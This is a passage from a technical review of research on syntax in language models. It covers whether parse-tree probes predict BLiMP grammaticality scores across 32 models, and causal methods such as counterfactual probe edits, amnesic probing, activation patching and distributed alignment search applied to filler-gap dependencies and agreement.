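The 32 models had between 14 million and 8 billion weights. Twenty-one were GPT-style models, including versions of GPT-2, Pythia and Llama; seven were relatives of BERT; and four were versions of T5, which reads a text with one network and writes with another. Agarwal and colleagues trained three syntax probes on Penn Treebank sentences with Universal Dependencies trees from a parser. The first was the structural probe, and the second was the variant that splits its matrix into a rotation and a scaling of each dimension. The third, the head-word probe, picks each word's head from all the other words in the sentence, so it also recovers the direction of the links. To reduce the influence of word meaning, they subtracted each word's input vector from its activation. For each model, they chose the layer that gave the best trees on Penn Treebank test sentences,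 then applied the probe to the acceptable sentences of BLiMP.

Tree scores and BLiMP scores could correlate for reasons unrelated to syntax. A model with more training data may simply have better activations in every respect, which would raise both scores. The study therefore included a control probe for word similarity, which predicts the distance between the GloVe vectors of every two words of the same class in a sentence, such as "chef" and "store". GloVe gives each word one fixed vector based on the words that tend to occur near it. This control measures how well a model's activations capture something other than syntax, whereas Hewitt and Liang's selectivity measures how much a probe can memorise.

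The analysis treats each model as one data point and fits a straight line:

BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ · UUAS + error

A slope β₁ of 0.5 would mean that a model with a UUAS ten points higher tends to score five points higher on BLiMP. A second regression adds the control probe's score to test whether UUAS still predicts the BLiMP score after accounting for general quality.

### A nearly flat line

These results are for BLiMP as a whole. The adjusted R² is the share of the variation in accuracy that the line explains, with a correction for chance that can make it negative. The control has two rows because the structural and head-word probes did not always have the same best layer.

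| Probe | Slope | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Structural, rotation and scaling | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head-word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
| Control, structural probe's layer | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.032 |
| Control, head-word probe's layer | 0.043 | 0.031 | 0.117 |

In the first row, a 10-point increase in UUAS is associated with a 1.3-point increase on BLiMP, and a slope of that size could easily arise by chance. The only significant predictor in the table is a control probe unrelated to trees, and it also explains little of the variation.

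The total across phenomena could hide a relationship, because even a perfect parse doesn't reveal some errors, such as "boasting Mark". But readable trees predicted grammatical behaviour no better for the phenomena where the tree should matter most. The structural probe's slope was −0.108 for subject-verb agreement and −0.028 for filler-gap dependencies. Of the 13 phenomena that Agarwal and colleagues analysed, seven had positive slopes and six had negative slopes.

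The structural probe and its variant significantly predicted accuracy only on anaphor agreement, with slopes of 0.165 (p = 0.019 after correction for the number of phenomena) and 0.173. The head-word probe showed no such link. Agarwal and colleagues consider the result probably spurious, because the control probe predicted accuracy on irregular forms just as well, with a slope of 0.287 (p = 0.009). This comparison shows that a significant result for one phenomenon is weak evidence of syntax, but it does not establish that the anaphor result is spurious. Adding the control to the regression left the slope for anaphor agreement at 0.168, and the control, which probes for word similarity, might have a real connection to irregular forms because they test knowledge of individual words.

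### Single links and single sentences

Most links in a tree are irrelevant to the contrast in a pair, so Agarwal and colleagues looked at the decisive link in four difficult sets. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", that link joins "prints" to "aggravate". In the filler-gap sets, it joins a word like "what" to the verb whose object it is. For each pair, they checked whether the probe had found the link and whether the model had preferred the right sentence. In three of the four sets, the two matched in only about 40 to 60% of pairs for most models.

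A match rate near chance does not by itself show that the two outcomes are unrelated, because the rate also depends on how often each occurs. Suppose the probe finds the link in 30% of sentences and the model gets 90% of pairs right. Even if the model never failed where the probe succeeded, the two would match in only 40% of cases. A correlation between the two outcomes within each model would be easier to interpret.

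Some of the mismatches are probably probe errors, because the agreement sets contain the kind of competing noun that caused errors in the probes of Diego-Simón and colleagues. The annotation scheme is also a difficulty, because in "the plays have alarmed" the verb that agrees with the subject is "have", but Universal Dependencies attaches "plays" to "alarmed". After removing such cases, Agarwal and colleagues had only 236 and 345 of the 1,000 pairs left in the two agreement sets.

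They also compared sentences within each model. If the probed tree reflects what the model relies on, UUAS should be higher for the pairs that the model gets right. No model showed a significant difference in this direction in 41 of the 67 sets, and at least five models showed one in only eight sets. This test avoids differences between models, but its statistical power is limited. Sentences from one template have similar trees, so their UUAS may vary little, and there are few failures to compare when a model gets nearly every pair right.

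### How much 32 models can show

A study of 32 models can miss a moderate relationship. If the models were independent, it would detect a true correlation of 0.5 about 84% of the time, but one of 0.3 only about 39% of the time. The observed correlation between UUAS and overall accuracy was about 0.28, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.07 to 0.57, so the conclusion that probing "does not at all predict" performance is too strong. The models also aren't independent, since four are versions of GPT-2, four of Pythia and five of Llama.

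With the correction for multiple tests, the strongest of the 13 correlations for single phenomena has to reach about 0.5 to be significant. Binding, which concerns the nouns that words like "himself" can refer to, fell short at about 0.45. Ellipsis had an equally strong correlation in the opposite direction, so it would be unwise to read much into either.

The slopes are stronger evidence for the negative conclusion than the p-values. For BLiMP as a whole, the 95% confidence interval of the structural probe's slope runs from about −0.04 to 0.30. Even at the upper end, a large gain of ten UUAS points would correspond to a gain of three points in accuracy. For subject-verb agreement, the upper end is 0.09, so the same UUAS gain would correspond to less than one point of accuracy.

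A flat line can also result from too little variation in the scores. Warstadt and colleagues found that four sizes of GPT-2 had nearly the same BLiMP accuracy, although the largest has 13 times as many weights as the smallest. Scores vary much more across a wider range of models. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 papers on syntax in transformers and found large differences on every BLiMP phenomenon. Larger models and models with more training data generally did better, and models that were good at one phenomenon tended to be good at the others. So there is a general grammatical ability for a probe to predict, at least as BLiMP measures it.

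Mixing architectures may also obscure a relationship, because GPT-style models are at a disadvantage on UUAS and BERT-style models' BLiMP scores come from a different formula. UUAS might predict accuracy within each group but not across all 32 models. The regressions had no term for architecture or size, so they can't rule this out.

#### From newspapers to templates

The probes were trained on newspaper sentences, while BLiMP consists of sentences like "Sam ran around some glaciers". *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises the benchmark for implausible meanings and a lack of structural variety. Agarwal and colleagues respond to the concern that the probes may not transfer to BLiMP by noting that tree scores there were in a similar range to those on the treebank, which makes a general breakdown of the probes unlikely. But if a probe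 parses a template incorrectly, it may repeat the error in hundreds of sentences, and so can the parser that supplies the reference trees. Training the probes on some of the templates and testing them on others would show how much this matters.

### Outcomes that probes do predict

Probe accuracy is a useful guide to performance on a task that resembles the probe's own. In *Sort by Structure*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank (2022) trained a linear dependency probe and a full parser for 46 combinations of model and language, to learn which language model to build a parser on. When two combinations were compared, the one with the higher probe score also had the better parser 79% of the time. Some of this success may come from differences between languages, since probe scores also predicted which languages are harder to parse.

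The main exception was RemBERT, a multilingual model. Its activations yielded poor trees, but it made the best parser in four of the nine languages once its own weights could be trained. Without RemBERT, the success rate was 89%. RemBERT's low probe score was therefore an accurate description of its activations but a poor guide to what it could learn to do.

A probe can also target grammaticality directly. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, Li and Kim (2026) averaged the activations of grammatical sentences and of ungrammatical ones, and used the difference between the averages as a direction. The probe classifies a new sentence as grammatical if its activation points towards the grammatical side. They fitted it to example sentences from linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested it on BLiMP in 25 models. It worked on 9 of BLiMP's 67 sets in the smallest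 model, which has 14 million weights, and on 63 in a model with 14 billion.

When Li and Kim fitted this probe to improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model, so the probe did not just detect improbable sentences. In larger models, it sometimes separated the pairs better than the models' own probabilities did. Activations can thus contain a grammatical distinction that the output doesn't fully reflect, which is another reason a probe and a behavioural test might disagree. Nobody has yet shown how this probe's direction relates to the parse tree. One could check whether dependency probes fail more often on sentences that this probe classifies as ungrammatical.

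### Comparing models and explaining one

The 32-model study undermines the use of UUAS as a measure of grammatical skill. Someone who wants to know which of two models handles English grammar better should test them on sentences, because a difference in UUAS says almost nothing about it. The review by Graichen and colleagues points the same way. Of 147 studies that used probes, 85% reported finding syntactic information, with little difference between phenomena, although models clearly handle some phenomena better than others in behavioural tests. (The 85% may be inflated, because positive results are easier to publish.)

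Comparing UUAS and BLiMP scores across models does not show whether a particular model uses its tree. If all 32 models used the tree equally well to find the subject of a verb, they would still differ on BLiMP, because some have learned more about verbs like "boast". They would also differ in UUAS, because some store the tree in a form that suits a linear probe. The line relating the two scores could therefore be flat even if every model relied on its tree. A steep line would not prove reliance either, since more training could improve the trees and the judgements separately. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) had already found that probes can recover properties such as tense about equally well whether or not a network's task requires them.

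In BERT experiments by Chen and colleagues, tree-like attention did not predict BLiMP accuracy across 25 ordinary models, but penalising it during training lowered accuracy from 74% to 67%. The 25 models had probably all learned enough of this kind of attention that the remaining differences between them did not matter.

Agarwal and colleagues did not intervene on any model, reasoning that there was no correlation left to explain. The BERT result suggests that this is a poor reason not to intervene, since a component can matter in every model without explaining the differences between them. Experiments on a single model can detect such a component. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), for example, amplifying three attention heads in Pythia 1B improved or preserved accuracy on BLiMP's filler-gap pairs.

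## Changing the encoded parse and watching the prediction

A probe can read a parse from an activation even if the rest of the network doesn't use the parse. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, a and b, where b is 1 for one parse of a sentence and −1 for the other, and the next layer computes 3a + 0b. A probe that reads b will identify the parse every time, but b has no effect on the output. It might be left over from an earlier layer that used it, or be a by-product of some other computation. Changing b from 1 to −1 would show that the next layer doesn't use it, because the output would stay the same.

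### Deleting a property

Amnesic probing, the forerunner of this approach, deletes a property from the activations. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear classifier to predict the property, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated this until no linear classifier could do better than always guessing the most common label. They then tested how well BERT could name words that were visible in its input. Deleting the type of each word's dependency relation lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 7.1%. Deleting information about where phrases begin did not lower accuracy, although a probe had identified phrase beginnings with 85% accuracy.

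The result for dependency relations is weaker than it looks, because the procedure removed 738 directions from activations with 768 dimensions, and removing as many random directions lowered accuracy to 12.3%. When Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) reran the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, removing random directions lowered accuracy more than removing the targeted ones. They then tried two more precise methods, which remove only 41 directions, one for each type of relation. These methods lowered accuracy to 79.5% and 86.8%, while removing 41 random directions left it at about 94%. This is better evidence that BERT uses the relation types, although 41 random directions probably contain less information overall than 41 directions chosen to separate groups of words.

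### Editing the parse of an ambiguous sentence

Deleting a property can show that it matters, but not how the network uses it. In *What if This Modified That?*, Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) replaced one encoded parse with another and checked whether the prediction changed to match. For example, BERT had to fill in the blank in "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling". The verb should be "were" if "the boy and the dog" is one phrase, meaning the woman saw both falling, but "was" if "and" joins two clauses and only the dog was falling.

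They ran the sentence through the first layers of BERT-large and applied a probe to the activations. They then compared the probe's output with the parse they wanted and adjusted the activations to reduce the difference:

z′ ← z′ − η ∇L(f(z′), p)

Here z′ stands for the activations being edited, f for the probe, p for the desired parse, L for the probe's loss and η for the step size. The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each step moves the activations the opposite way. The weights of BERT and the probe stay fixed. Tucker and colleagues stopped when the loss had not improved for 5,000 steps. They then passed the edited activations, which they call counterfactual embeddings, through the remaining layers.

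In a standard dependency tree, "dog" and "falling" are one link apart in the "was" parse and two links apart in the "were" parse, where "dog" depends on "boy". Suppose a simplified probe uses only one direction, and the activations of the two words differ by x = 1.2 in that direction. The probe then predicts a distance of x² = 1.44. To move towards the "were" parse, the edit reduces |x² − 2|, which has a slope of −2.4 at x = 1.2. A step of size 0.01 raises x to 1.224 and the predicted distance to 1.50. A step of the same size towards the "was" parse lowers x to 1.176 and the predicted distance to 1.38.

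#### Which probes and layers worked

Tucker and colleagues made 243 sentences of this kind. They measured what share of the total probability of five candidate words, including "was" and "were", went to words that fit the plural parse. They also used 60 garden-path sentences, whose beginnings tend to mislead readers about the structure. In "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran", filling the blank with an adverb like "immediately" means that the vet ran, while "she" means that the dog scratched the vet.

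The edits worked best with a distance probe that had three layers instead of Hewitt and Manning's single linear map. These are the layers of BERT-large, which has 24, where the effects were significant:

| Sentences | Edit raised the matching words above their original probability | Edits towards the two parses had different effects |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination (plural words) | 6–14, among others | 4–21 |
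| Garden path (adverbs) | 4–13 | 5–19 |

Edits with the linear distance probe also changed the predictions in the expected direction, but less strongly. Edits with depth probes had no consistent effect, even though those probes performed well on ordinary sentences. Tucker and colleagues concluded that BERT uses a representation of syntax based on distances. The statistical tests support this only for a narrow range of sentences, because all 243 coordination sentences come from one template with three options for each of five words.

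The results were much weaker for a BERT model further trained to answer questions. For example, it was given "The smart women and rich men who were desperate bribed the judge" and asked "Who was desperate?" The answer should include the women only if the relative clause describes both groups. Across 192 such sentences and 144 like "The girl saw the boy with the telescope", the choice of layer affected the answer more than the choice of parse, although the probe recovered the intended parse from the edited activations. Tucker and colleagues suggested that this model might not use syntax, but acknowledged that they had not proved it.

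### How a second copy can hide an effect

A year later, *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022) offered another explanation for such negative results. If the activations encode the parse more than once, the probe may use one copy and the network another. Suppose the activation (1, 1) encodes a parse twice, once in each number, and (−1, −1) would encode the alternative. If the probe reads only the second number, the edit produces (1, −1). The probe now outputs the alternative parse, but a network that uses only the first number gives the same output as before.

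Their solution, the dropout probe, sets a random selection of its inputs to zero during training. A probe that relies only on the second number fails whenever that number is missing, so it learns to use both. If it gives them equal weight, the edit changes both equally and produces (−1, −1). Dropout is off during the edit.

To check for redundancy, Tucker and colleagues split BERT's activations into halves and estimated how much information each contained about a word's depth in the tree. The first half contained 2.2 nats (a unit of information), the second 2.6 and the full activation 2.7, so most of the information must be in both halves. This makes their explanation possible, but it doesn't show that the network and the earlier probes used different copies.

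The edits provide more direct evidence. With dropout, depth probes also changed BERT's predictions in the expected direction, so their earlier failure didn't show that BERT ignores depth. Dropout also overturned the negative result for question answering. In one set of questions, edits to layer 2 changed the answer probabilities by at most 2% with an ordinary distance probe and by about 20% with a probe that had a dropout rate of 0.5. Dropout made the probes worse at parsing, so greater accuracy can't explain the larger effects.

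However, the reversal is less complete than it appears from these numbers. The follow-up used a smaller BERT model and trained its probes for longer, which alone strengthened the effect of the ordinary distance probe. The largest effects came from new questions such as "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?" Effects were smaller for relative clauses and for sentences like the telescope example, the two types that had produced the original negative result.

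Tucker and colleagues also used the edits to improve answers. They wrote 288 items such as "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which were green. What was green?", where the verb shows that the keys were green. Editing layer 4 towards the correct parse improved the model's answers, usually more with dropout than without. Random damage to the activations would be unlikely to improve them. The result shows that the later layers can use a parse when an edit supplies it, but not that they normally rely on one.

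Dropout did not produce an effect in every model. In two models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, the edits never changed the probabilities by more than 1%. Both models always answered that the second sentence followed, whichever parse the edit encoded. They may ignore the parse in these sentences, but they are also poor test cases because they give the same answer to every item.

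### From BERT to models that predict the next word

Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, applied the method to GPT-2. Their probes predict the steps of a parser that builds the tree from left to right. In "Even though the band left the party", "the party" may be the object of "left" or the subject of a new clause. Editing layer 2 towards the new-clause reading made a continuation that fits it about eight times as likely on average, though Eisape and colleagues describe the effects as small in absolute terms. Two of the three types of probe did not work, including the one based on tree distances.

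In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) edited Pythia-70m, a small GPT-style model, without using a parse probe. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large set, to find features that respond to subjects, objects and the ends of clauses. Given "After the politician signed the bill", the model preferred a continuation in which "the bill" is the object. Turning the subject features on, turning the object features off and changing the clause features reversed this preference. Changing the same number of random features had no effect.

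They also asked the larger Gemma 2 2B questions about such sentences. It answered 71 to 83% correctly, but changing its subject and object features barely affected the answers. A model can therefore use grammatical features to predict the next word but hardly use them to answer questions about the same sentence, so a negative result on question answering doesn't necessarily mean the probe is flawed.

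### Activations the network never produces

The loss that guides Tucker and colleagues' edits measures only whether the probe outputs the desired parse, so it doesn't keep the activations close to those that BERT produces for real sentences. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily an intervention can push activations outside their natural range. If natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. They also found that three common intervention methods produce unnatural activations in real language models.

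An edit that produces an unnatural activation is harmless if the unnatural part has no effect on the later layers. But it could also trigger a computation that never occurs on ordinary text and happens to produce the expected word. The edit would then seem to confirm that the network uses the parse, even though the network normally does something else. The risk is real for edits made by gradient descent, because adversarial attacks use the same technique to find small changes that make a network fail.

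Tucker and colleagues replied in 2021 that adversarial attacks are meant to produce a wrong answer, while their edits select one of two valid parses. Comparing the two parses does rule out general damage, which would be unlikely to favour "were" after one edit and "was" after the other. But a valid parse doesn't guarantee a natural activation. In the 2022 study, the probes with the most dropout improved the answers less when the edits went furthest, and Tucker and colleagues suspected unnatural activations were the reason.

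Measuring how far an edited activation is from natural ones may not reveal whether an intervention worked through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the test sentences but could produce the expected answer after an intervention. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", the interventions that worked through a hidden pathway produced activations that tended to be closer to the nearest natural ones than those from other successful interventions.

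They instead force each unit in the later layers to stay within the range it has on natural sentences with the same output, and measure how much of the intervention's effect disappears. This detected hidden pathways well when single units went out of range, but less reliably when only the combination of values was unusual. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on units outside their natural range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did so in one agreement test, where the intervention had to avoid the directions that normally carry the information. The same check would work for edits of a parse, though these interventions were not parse edits. Grant and colleagues suggest reducing the problem by adding a loss term that keeps edited activations close to natural ones.

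### Properties that change along with the parse

Even a natural-looking edit may change something other than the parse. In the coordination sentences, the plural parse always goes with a plural verb. Diego-Simón and colleagues found signs that probes use number agreement as a clue to the tree, so gradient descent could lower the loss by marking the blank as a plural verb. BERT would then predict "were" without using the parse. In the garden-path sentences, the edit could similarly mark the blank as an adverb.

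Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this problem can arise even when the target property alone would be enough for perfect accuracy. A linear classifier may still give weight to a correlated property, because using both can separate the classes by a wider margin. One could test for this in the coordination sentences by editing only the words before the blank, so that the later layers would have to compute the verb's number from the edited parse.

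Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured such side effects. They edited BERT's activation for a missing verb to change whether it encoded a singular or plural subject, then checked the result with separately trained probes. A perfect edit would score 1 for changing the subject's number and 1 for preserving the number of another noun just before the verb. In the last layer, the best gradient-based method scored 0.89 and 0.40, so it also substantially changed how the other noun's number was encoded. A linear method scored 1.00 and 0.72. In layers 1 to 9, however, the gradient-based methods were the most reliable. This is some reassurance about Tucker and colleagues' results, because they found effects mostly in early and middle layers.

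*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) introduced the linear method, and its experiment has the most thorough controls. In "The skater the officers love ___ happy", the missing verb is outside the relative clause and should agree with "skater". Ravfogel and colleagues edited BERT's activation for the blank to encode a position inside the clause, which should make BERT predict a verb that agrees with "officers" instead. They found the directions to edit using past-tense sentences, where most English verbs have the same form for singular and plural, so the edit was unlikely to change the verb's number directly.

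In BERT-base, the edit raised the probability of the wrong verb form by up to 14 percentage points. It had no significant effect where grammar predicts none, such as when both nouns had the same number or the sentence had no relative clause. Edits in random directions did not produce the predicted pattern. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, though less strongly, so they did not just encode the wording of one template. A classifier could detect whether a word was inside a relative clause from any single layer's activations, but the edits had the predicted effect only in layers 5 to 8 of 12.

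## The components that handle filler-gap dependencies and agreement

Tucker and colleagues used a probe to edit the parse that BERT's activations encode, which risks creating activations that BERT would never produce on its own. Activation patching instead copies an activation from one sentence into another, without a probe. Researchers can use it to test which parts of a model pass grammatical information from word to word.

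Many of these experiments use filler-gap dependencies. In "The man knows who the teacher liked", "who" comes before "the teacher", but readers understand it as the object of "liked". "Who" is the filler, and the empty position after "liked" is the gap. In a dependency tree, one link joins "who" to "liked". A model that has made this connection should accept a full stop after "liked". After "The man knows that the teacher liked", the object is still missing, so the model should expect a word like "her".

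### Copying an activation into another sentence

These two beginnings form a minimal pair. To patch an attention head, researchers run the model on the "who" sentence and store the head's output at "liked". They then run the model on the "that" sentence, replace the head's new output with the stored one, and run the later layers as usual. If this makes the model more likely to predict a full stop, the head's output carries information about the filler.

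The log-odds score measures the size of this shift:

score = log [ P(her)/P(.) × P′(.)/P′(her) ]

P is the probability of the next word in the "that" sentence before patching, and P′ is the probability afterwards. Suppose that patching changes the probability of "her" from 0.20 to 0.05 and that of the full stop from 0.02 to 0.30. "Her" is 10 times as likely as the full stop before patching, and the full stop is 6 times as likely as "her" afterwards, so the score is log(10 × 6), or about 4.1. A patch that changes nothing scores log(10 × 0.1) = 0.

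The copied activation is one the model really computes, but in a new context it can still trigger a normally dormant pathway, as parse edits can. A survey, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026), recommends checking that a result holds for different words, sentence templates and distractors.

### One direction for seven constructions

Patching replaces everything in an activation, including information that has nothing to do with the gap. Distributed alignment search replaces only the part along one direction, which it learns from examples. If b is the activation from the "that" sentence, s the one from the "who" sentence and a the learned direction, with length 1, the new activation is

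b + ((s − b)·a) a

For example, if b = (1, 2), s = (4, 6) and a = (1, 0), the result is (4, 2). Training adjusts a, but not the model's weights, until this swap makes the model predict the next word of the other sentence.

Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, applied this method to three Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion weights. They studied seven constructions:

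| Construction | With a gap | Without a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Question after "know" | I know who the man liked. | I know that the man liked him |
| Question after "wonder" | I wonder who the man liked. | I wonder if the man liked him |
| Direct question | Who did the man like? | Did the man like him |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked was | The boy and the man liked him |
| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked. | It was clear that the man liked the boy |
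| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked was | That the man liked it |
| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked. | Actually, the man liked the boy |

They trained a direction on six constructions and tested it on the seventh. If each construction had its own mechanism, the direction should fail on the seventh. It worked significantly better on the held-out construction than on two controls, at every word from the filler to the verb. One control was subject-verb agreement over a similar distance. In the other, the next word was also a full stop or a pronoun, but the choice depended on whether the verb takes an object, as "liked" does and "ran" doesn't.

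The shared direction is not purely grammatical. Even within one construction, where the tree is the same, transfer was weaker between sentences about people ("who") and sentences about things ("what").

Transfer also depended on how common a construction is. In a treebank of 16,622 English sentences, Boguraev and colleagues counted 308 embedded questions, such as those after "know", but only six pseudo-clefts. Directions learned from embedded questions worked well on other constructions, and pseudo-clefts benefited most from directions learned elsewhere. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that the model handles rare constructions with mechanisms it developed for common ones. But relative clauses, the most common construction with 504 examples, transferred little to the others, and topicalization, with six, benefited little from them. Boguraev and colleagues attribute these exceptions to grammatical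 differences from the other constructions, but with only seven constructions, it is easy to find such an explanation after seeing the results.

### Three heads in Pythia 1B

Boguraev and colleagues intervened on the combined output of whole layers, so different heads could have produced the same direction in different constructions. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Ryoma Kumon and Hitomi Yanaka patched individual attention heads and feed-forward blocks instead. They used the same seven constructions with a larger vocabulary and several possible next words.

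The same few of Pythia 1B's 128 attention heads stood out at the verb in all seven constructions, particularly heads 7.5, 7.6 and 9.2 (layer first, then head, both counted from zero). These heads also had high scores in 20 natural sentences from a treebank. The scores suggest that feed-forward blocks process the filler in the early layers, the heads carry information about it to the verb in the middle layers, and later feed-forward blocks turn that information into a prediction.

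A head that only detects question words could explain the result for five of the constructions, but not for clefts and topicalization, where the filler is a noun phrase such as "the boy".

As a control, Kumon and Yanaka patched sentences like "Paris is the capital of", where the next word depends on an earlier one through factual knowledge rather than grammar. The scores followed a different pattern, so the three heads do not carry every kind of information over that distance. Subject-verb agreement would have been a stricter control, because it would have shown whether the heads are specific to gaps or handle other grammatical dependencies too.

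In the larger Pythia models and two Gemma 3 models, the constructions also shared a small set of heads, though not the same heads as in Pythia 1B. Kumon and Yanaka also tested Pythia 1B at six points in its training. The scores of whole-layer activations were close to their final level by step 4,000 of 143,000 for questions after "know", but were still below it at step 10,000 for pseudo-clefts. The model ended up using the same mechanism for both constructions, which fits the idea that models come to process rare constructions with a mechanism they developed earlier for common ones.

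#### "Any" and "ever"

Kumon and Yanaka ran the same test on negative polarity items, words like "any" and "ever" that need a suitable context. "No student has liked any" can begin a sentence, but "The student has liked any" is odd. Questions, "if", "only" and superlatives such as "the fastest kid" also allow these words.

One linguistic theory explains many such contexts by a single property: a statement about a whole category also holds for its members. "No student ate fruit" implies "No student ate apples", while "A student ate fruit" does not imply "A student ate apples". An earlier study concluded that a small LSTM relied on this property. If Pythia did too, patching should identify the same components in all eight constructions that Kumon and Yanaka tested.

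With "no", information reached the last word in earlier layers than it did in other constructions. With "if" and with superlatives, different heads and feed-forward blocks had the highest scores. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that these words require a combination of grammar and meaning that varies with the context.

The comparison with filler-gap dependencies is imperfect. A gap rules out a following object, while "no" only permits "any" and leaves many other words possible. Kumon and Yanaka therefore compared the probability of "any" or "ever" between two sentences, instead of comparing two words. The words that permit "any" are also more varied than the fillers. These differences could make a common mechanism harder to detect, but they do not obviously explain why different heads matter at the last word.

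### Stronger heads, better judgements

Patching used only sentences with a missing object. When Kumon and Yanaka multiplied the outputs of the three heads by up to 1.5, Pythia's accuracy on BLiMP also improved for missing subjects and missing objects of prepositions. This suggests that the heads help with gaps in general.

Amplifying the three heads also improved accuracy beyond filler-gap dependencies, on negative polarity items, the reference of words like "himself" and subject-verb agreement. All the gains in agreement came from sentences where a prepositional phrase or relative clause separated the subject from its verb. Kumon and Yanaka propose that the heads capture hierarchical structure more broadly, but a general increase in the influence of earlier words might produce some of the same gains. Amplifying three other heads that work over similar distances would test this, but the paper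 does not report such a comparison.

The practical benefit was small. Amplifying the corresponding heads in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 1B raised accuracy on HANS from 52.3% to 54.9%. HANS tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and guessing would give about 50%.

### The trained direction on new words

Because distributed alignment search learns its direction from examples, it can pick up features of those examples that are unrelated to gaps. Kumon and Yanaka found that directions trained on one set of sentences worked on familiar words but failed to generalise to a second set with different vocabulary and templates. Plain patching, which requires no training, gave consistent results on both sets. Distributed alignment search also assigned less importance to attention in the early and middle layers, where patching had found the heads that carry the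 filler. Its results were closer to those of patching when they applied it to single heads.

This weakens the 2025 evidence for a shared direction, because Boguraev and colleagues tested on new sentences but not on an entirely new vocabulary. It does not overturn their conclusion, because patching, a different method, also supports it. Changing the vocabulary and the templates separately would show which of them the learned directions depend on.

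In *Causal Drawbridges*, Boguraev and Mahowald (2026) added a safeguard. For every direction, they trained another on the same sentence pairs with the labels swapped, then subtracted its score from the original's. If training can force a model to give any answer, the difference will be close to zero. This safeguard serves the same purpose as Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, but it does not test new vocabulary.

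### Child-sized amounts of text

Pythia was trained on far more text than any child hears. In *Filling in the Mechanisms*, Desai and Nair (2026) studied a small GPT-2-style model trained on about 100 million words, roughly what an English-speaking child has heard by age 12. The text included speech to children, subtitles and simplified Wikipedia articles. They trained directions on direct questions and on topicalization, then tested each on both constructions.

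After one million words, the effects were close to zero, with a log-odds score of about 0.8. The score was about 3 after ten million words and passed 8, their threshold for a strong effect, after about 50 million. These were the average scores at 100 million words:

| Direction trained on | Tested on questions | Tested on topicalization |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.56 | 6.21 |
| Topicalization | 7.82 | 9.79 |

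The direction learned from one construction also worked on the other, but less well. Matching "who" with people and "what" with things again strengthened the effect. Contrary to what Desai and Nair expected, transfer was better from topicalization to questions than from questions to topicalization, although questions are much more common. In the larger Pythia models, by contrast, topicalization was a poor source of transfer.

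Desai and Nair conclude that the model needs far more input than children, who show sensitivity to filler-gap dependencies at about 18 months. The comparison is loose because the evidence from children concerns behaviour, while the scores measure the effect of an intervention inside a network. No one has shown that understanding questions requires a score of 8, and a weaker internal effect might be enough for toddlers' sensitivity. Testing the model's behaviour at the same stages of training would make the comparison fairer. The scores also come from the trained method, which may overfit.

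### Units for agreement

A filler always fills a gap, whether it is a question word or a noun phrase, but agreement covers several relations. Verbs agree with subjects ("the keys are"), determiners with nouns ("these keys") and anaphors with the words they refer to ("the girls insulted themselves"). In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues asked whether language models handle these kinds of agreement with the same units, where a unit is a single number in the activations.

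Researchers used seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion weights and the 67 sets of minimal pairs in BLiMP. For each set, they recorded every unit's activation at the last token of the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They then used a t-test to choose the 1% of units whose activation size differed most reliably between the two. When they split a set in half and repeated the selection on each half, the two selections shared 63 to 95% of their units, depending on the set. When they randomly relabelled grammatical sentences as ungrammatical, the overlap was about 1%.

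The table shows the average share of selected units that two sets have in common:

| Comparison | Shared units |
|---|---|
| Two sets on determiners and nouns | 69% |
| Two sets on subjects and verbs | 40% |
| Two sets on anaphors | 23% |
| Sets on different types of agreement | 15–23% |
| Agreement and other grammatical phenomena | 6–8% |
| Agreement and badly chosen words | 13% |

Different types of agreement share more units with one another than with other grammatical phenomena. For the last row, Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced a noun or verb with another of similar length and frequency, which made the meaning odd but left the grammar intact. The resulting 13% is near the low end of the range for different types of agreement, so some of the shared units may respond to any unexpected word. Selecting units at the end of the sentence makes this more likely, because the model has processed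 the error by then.

#### Removing the units

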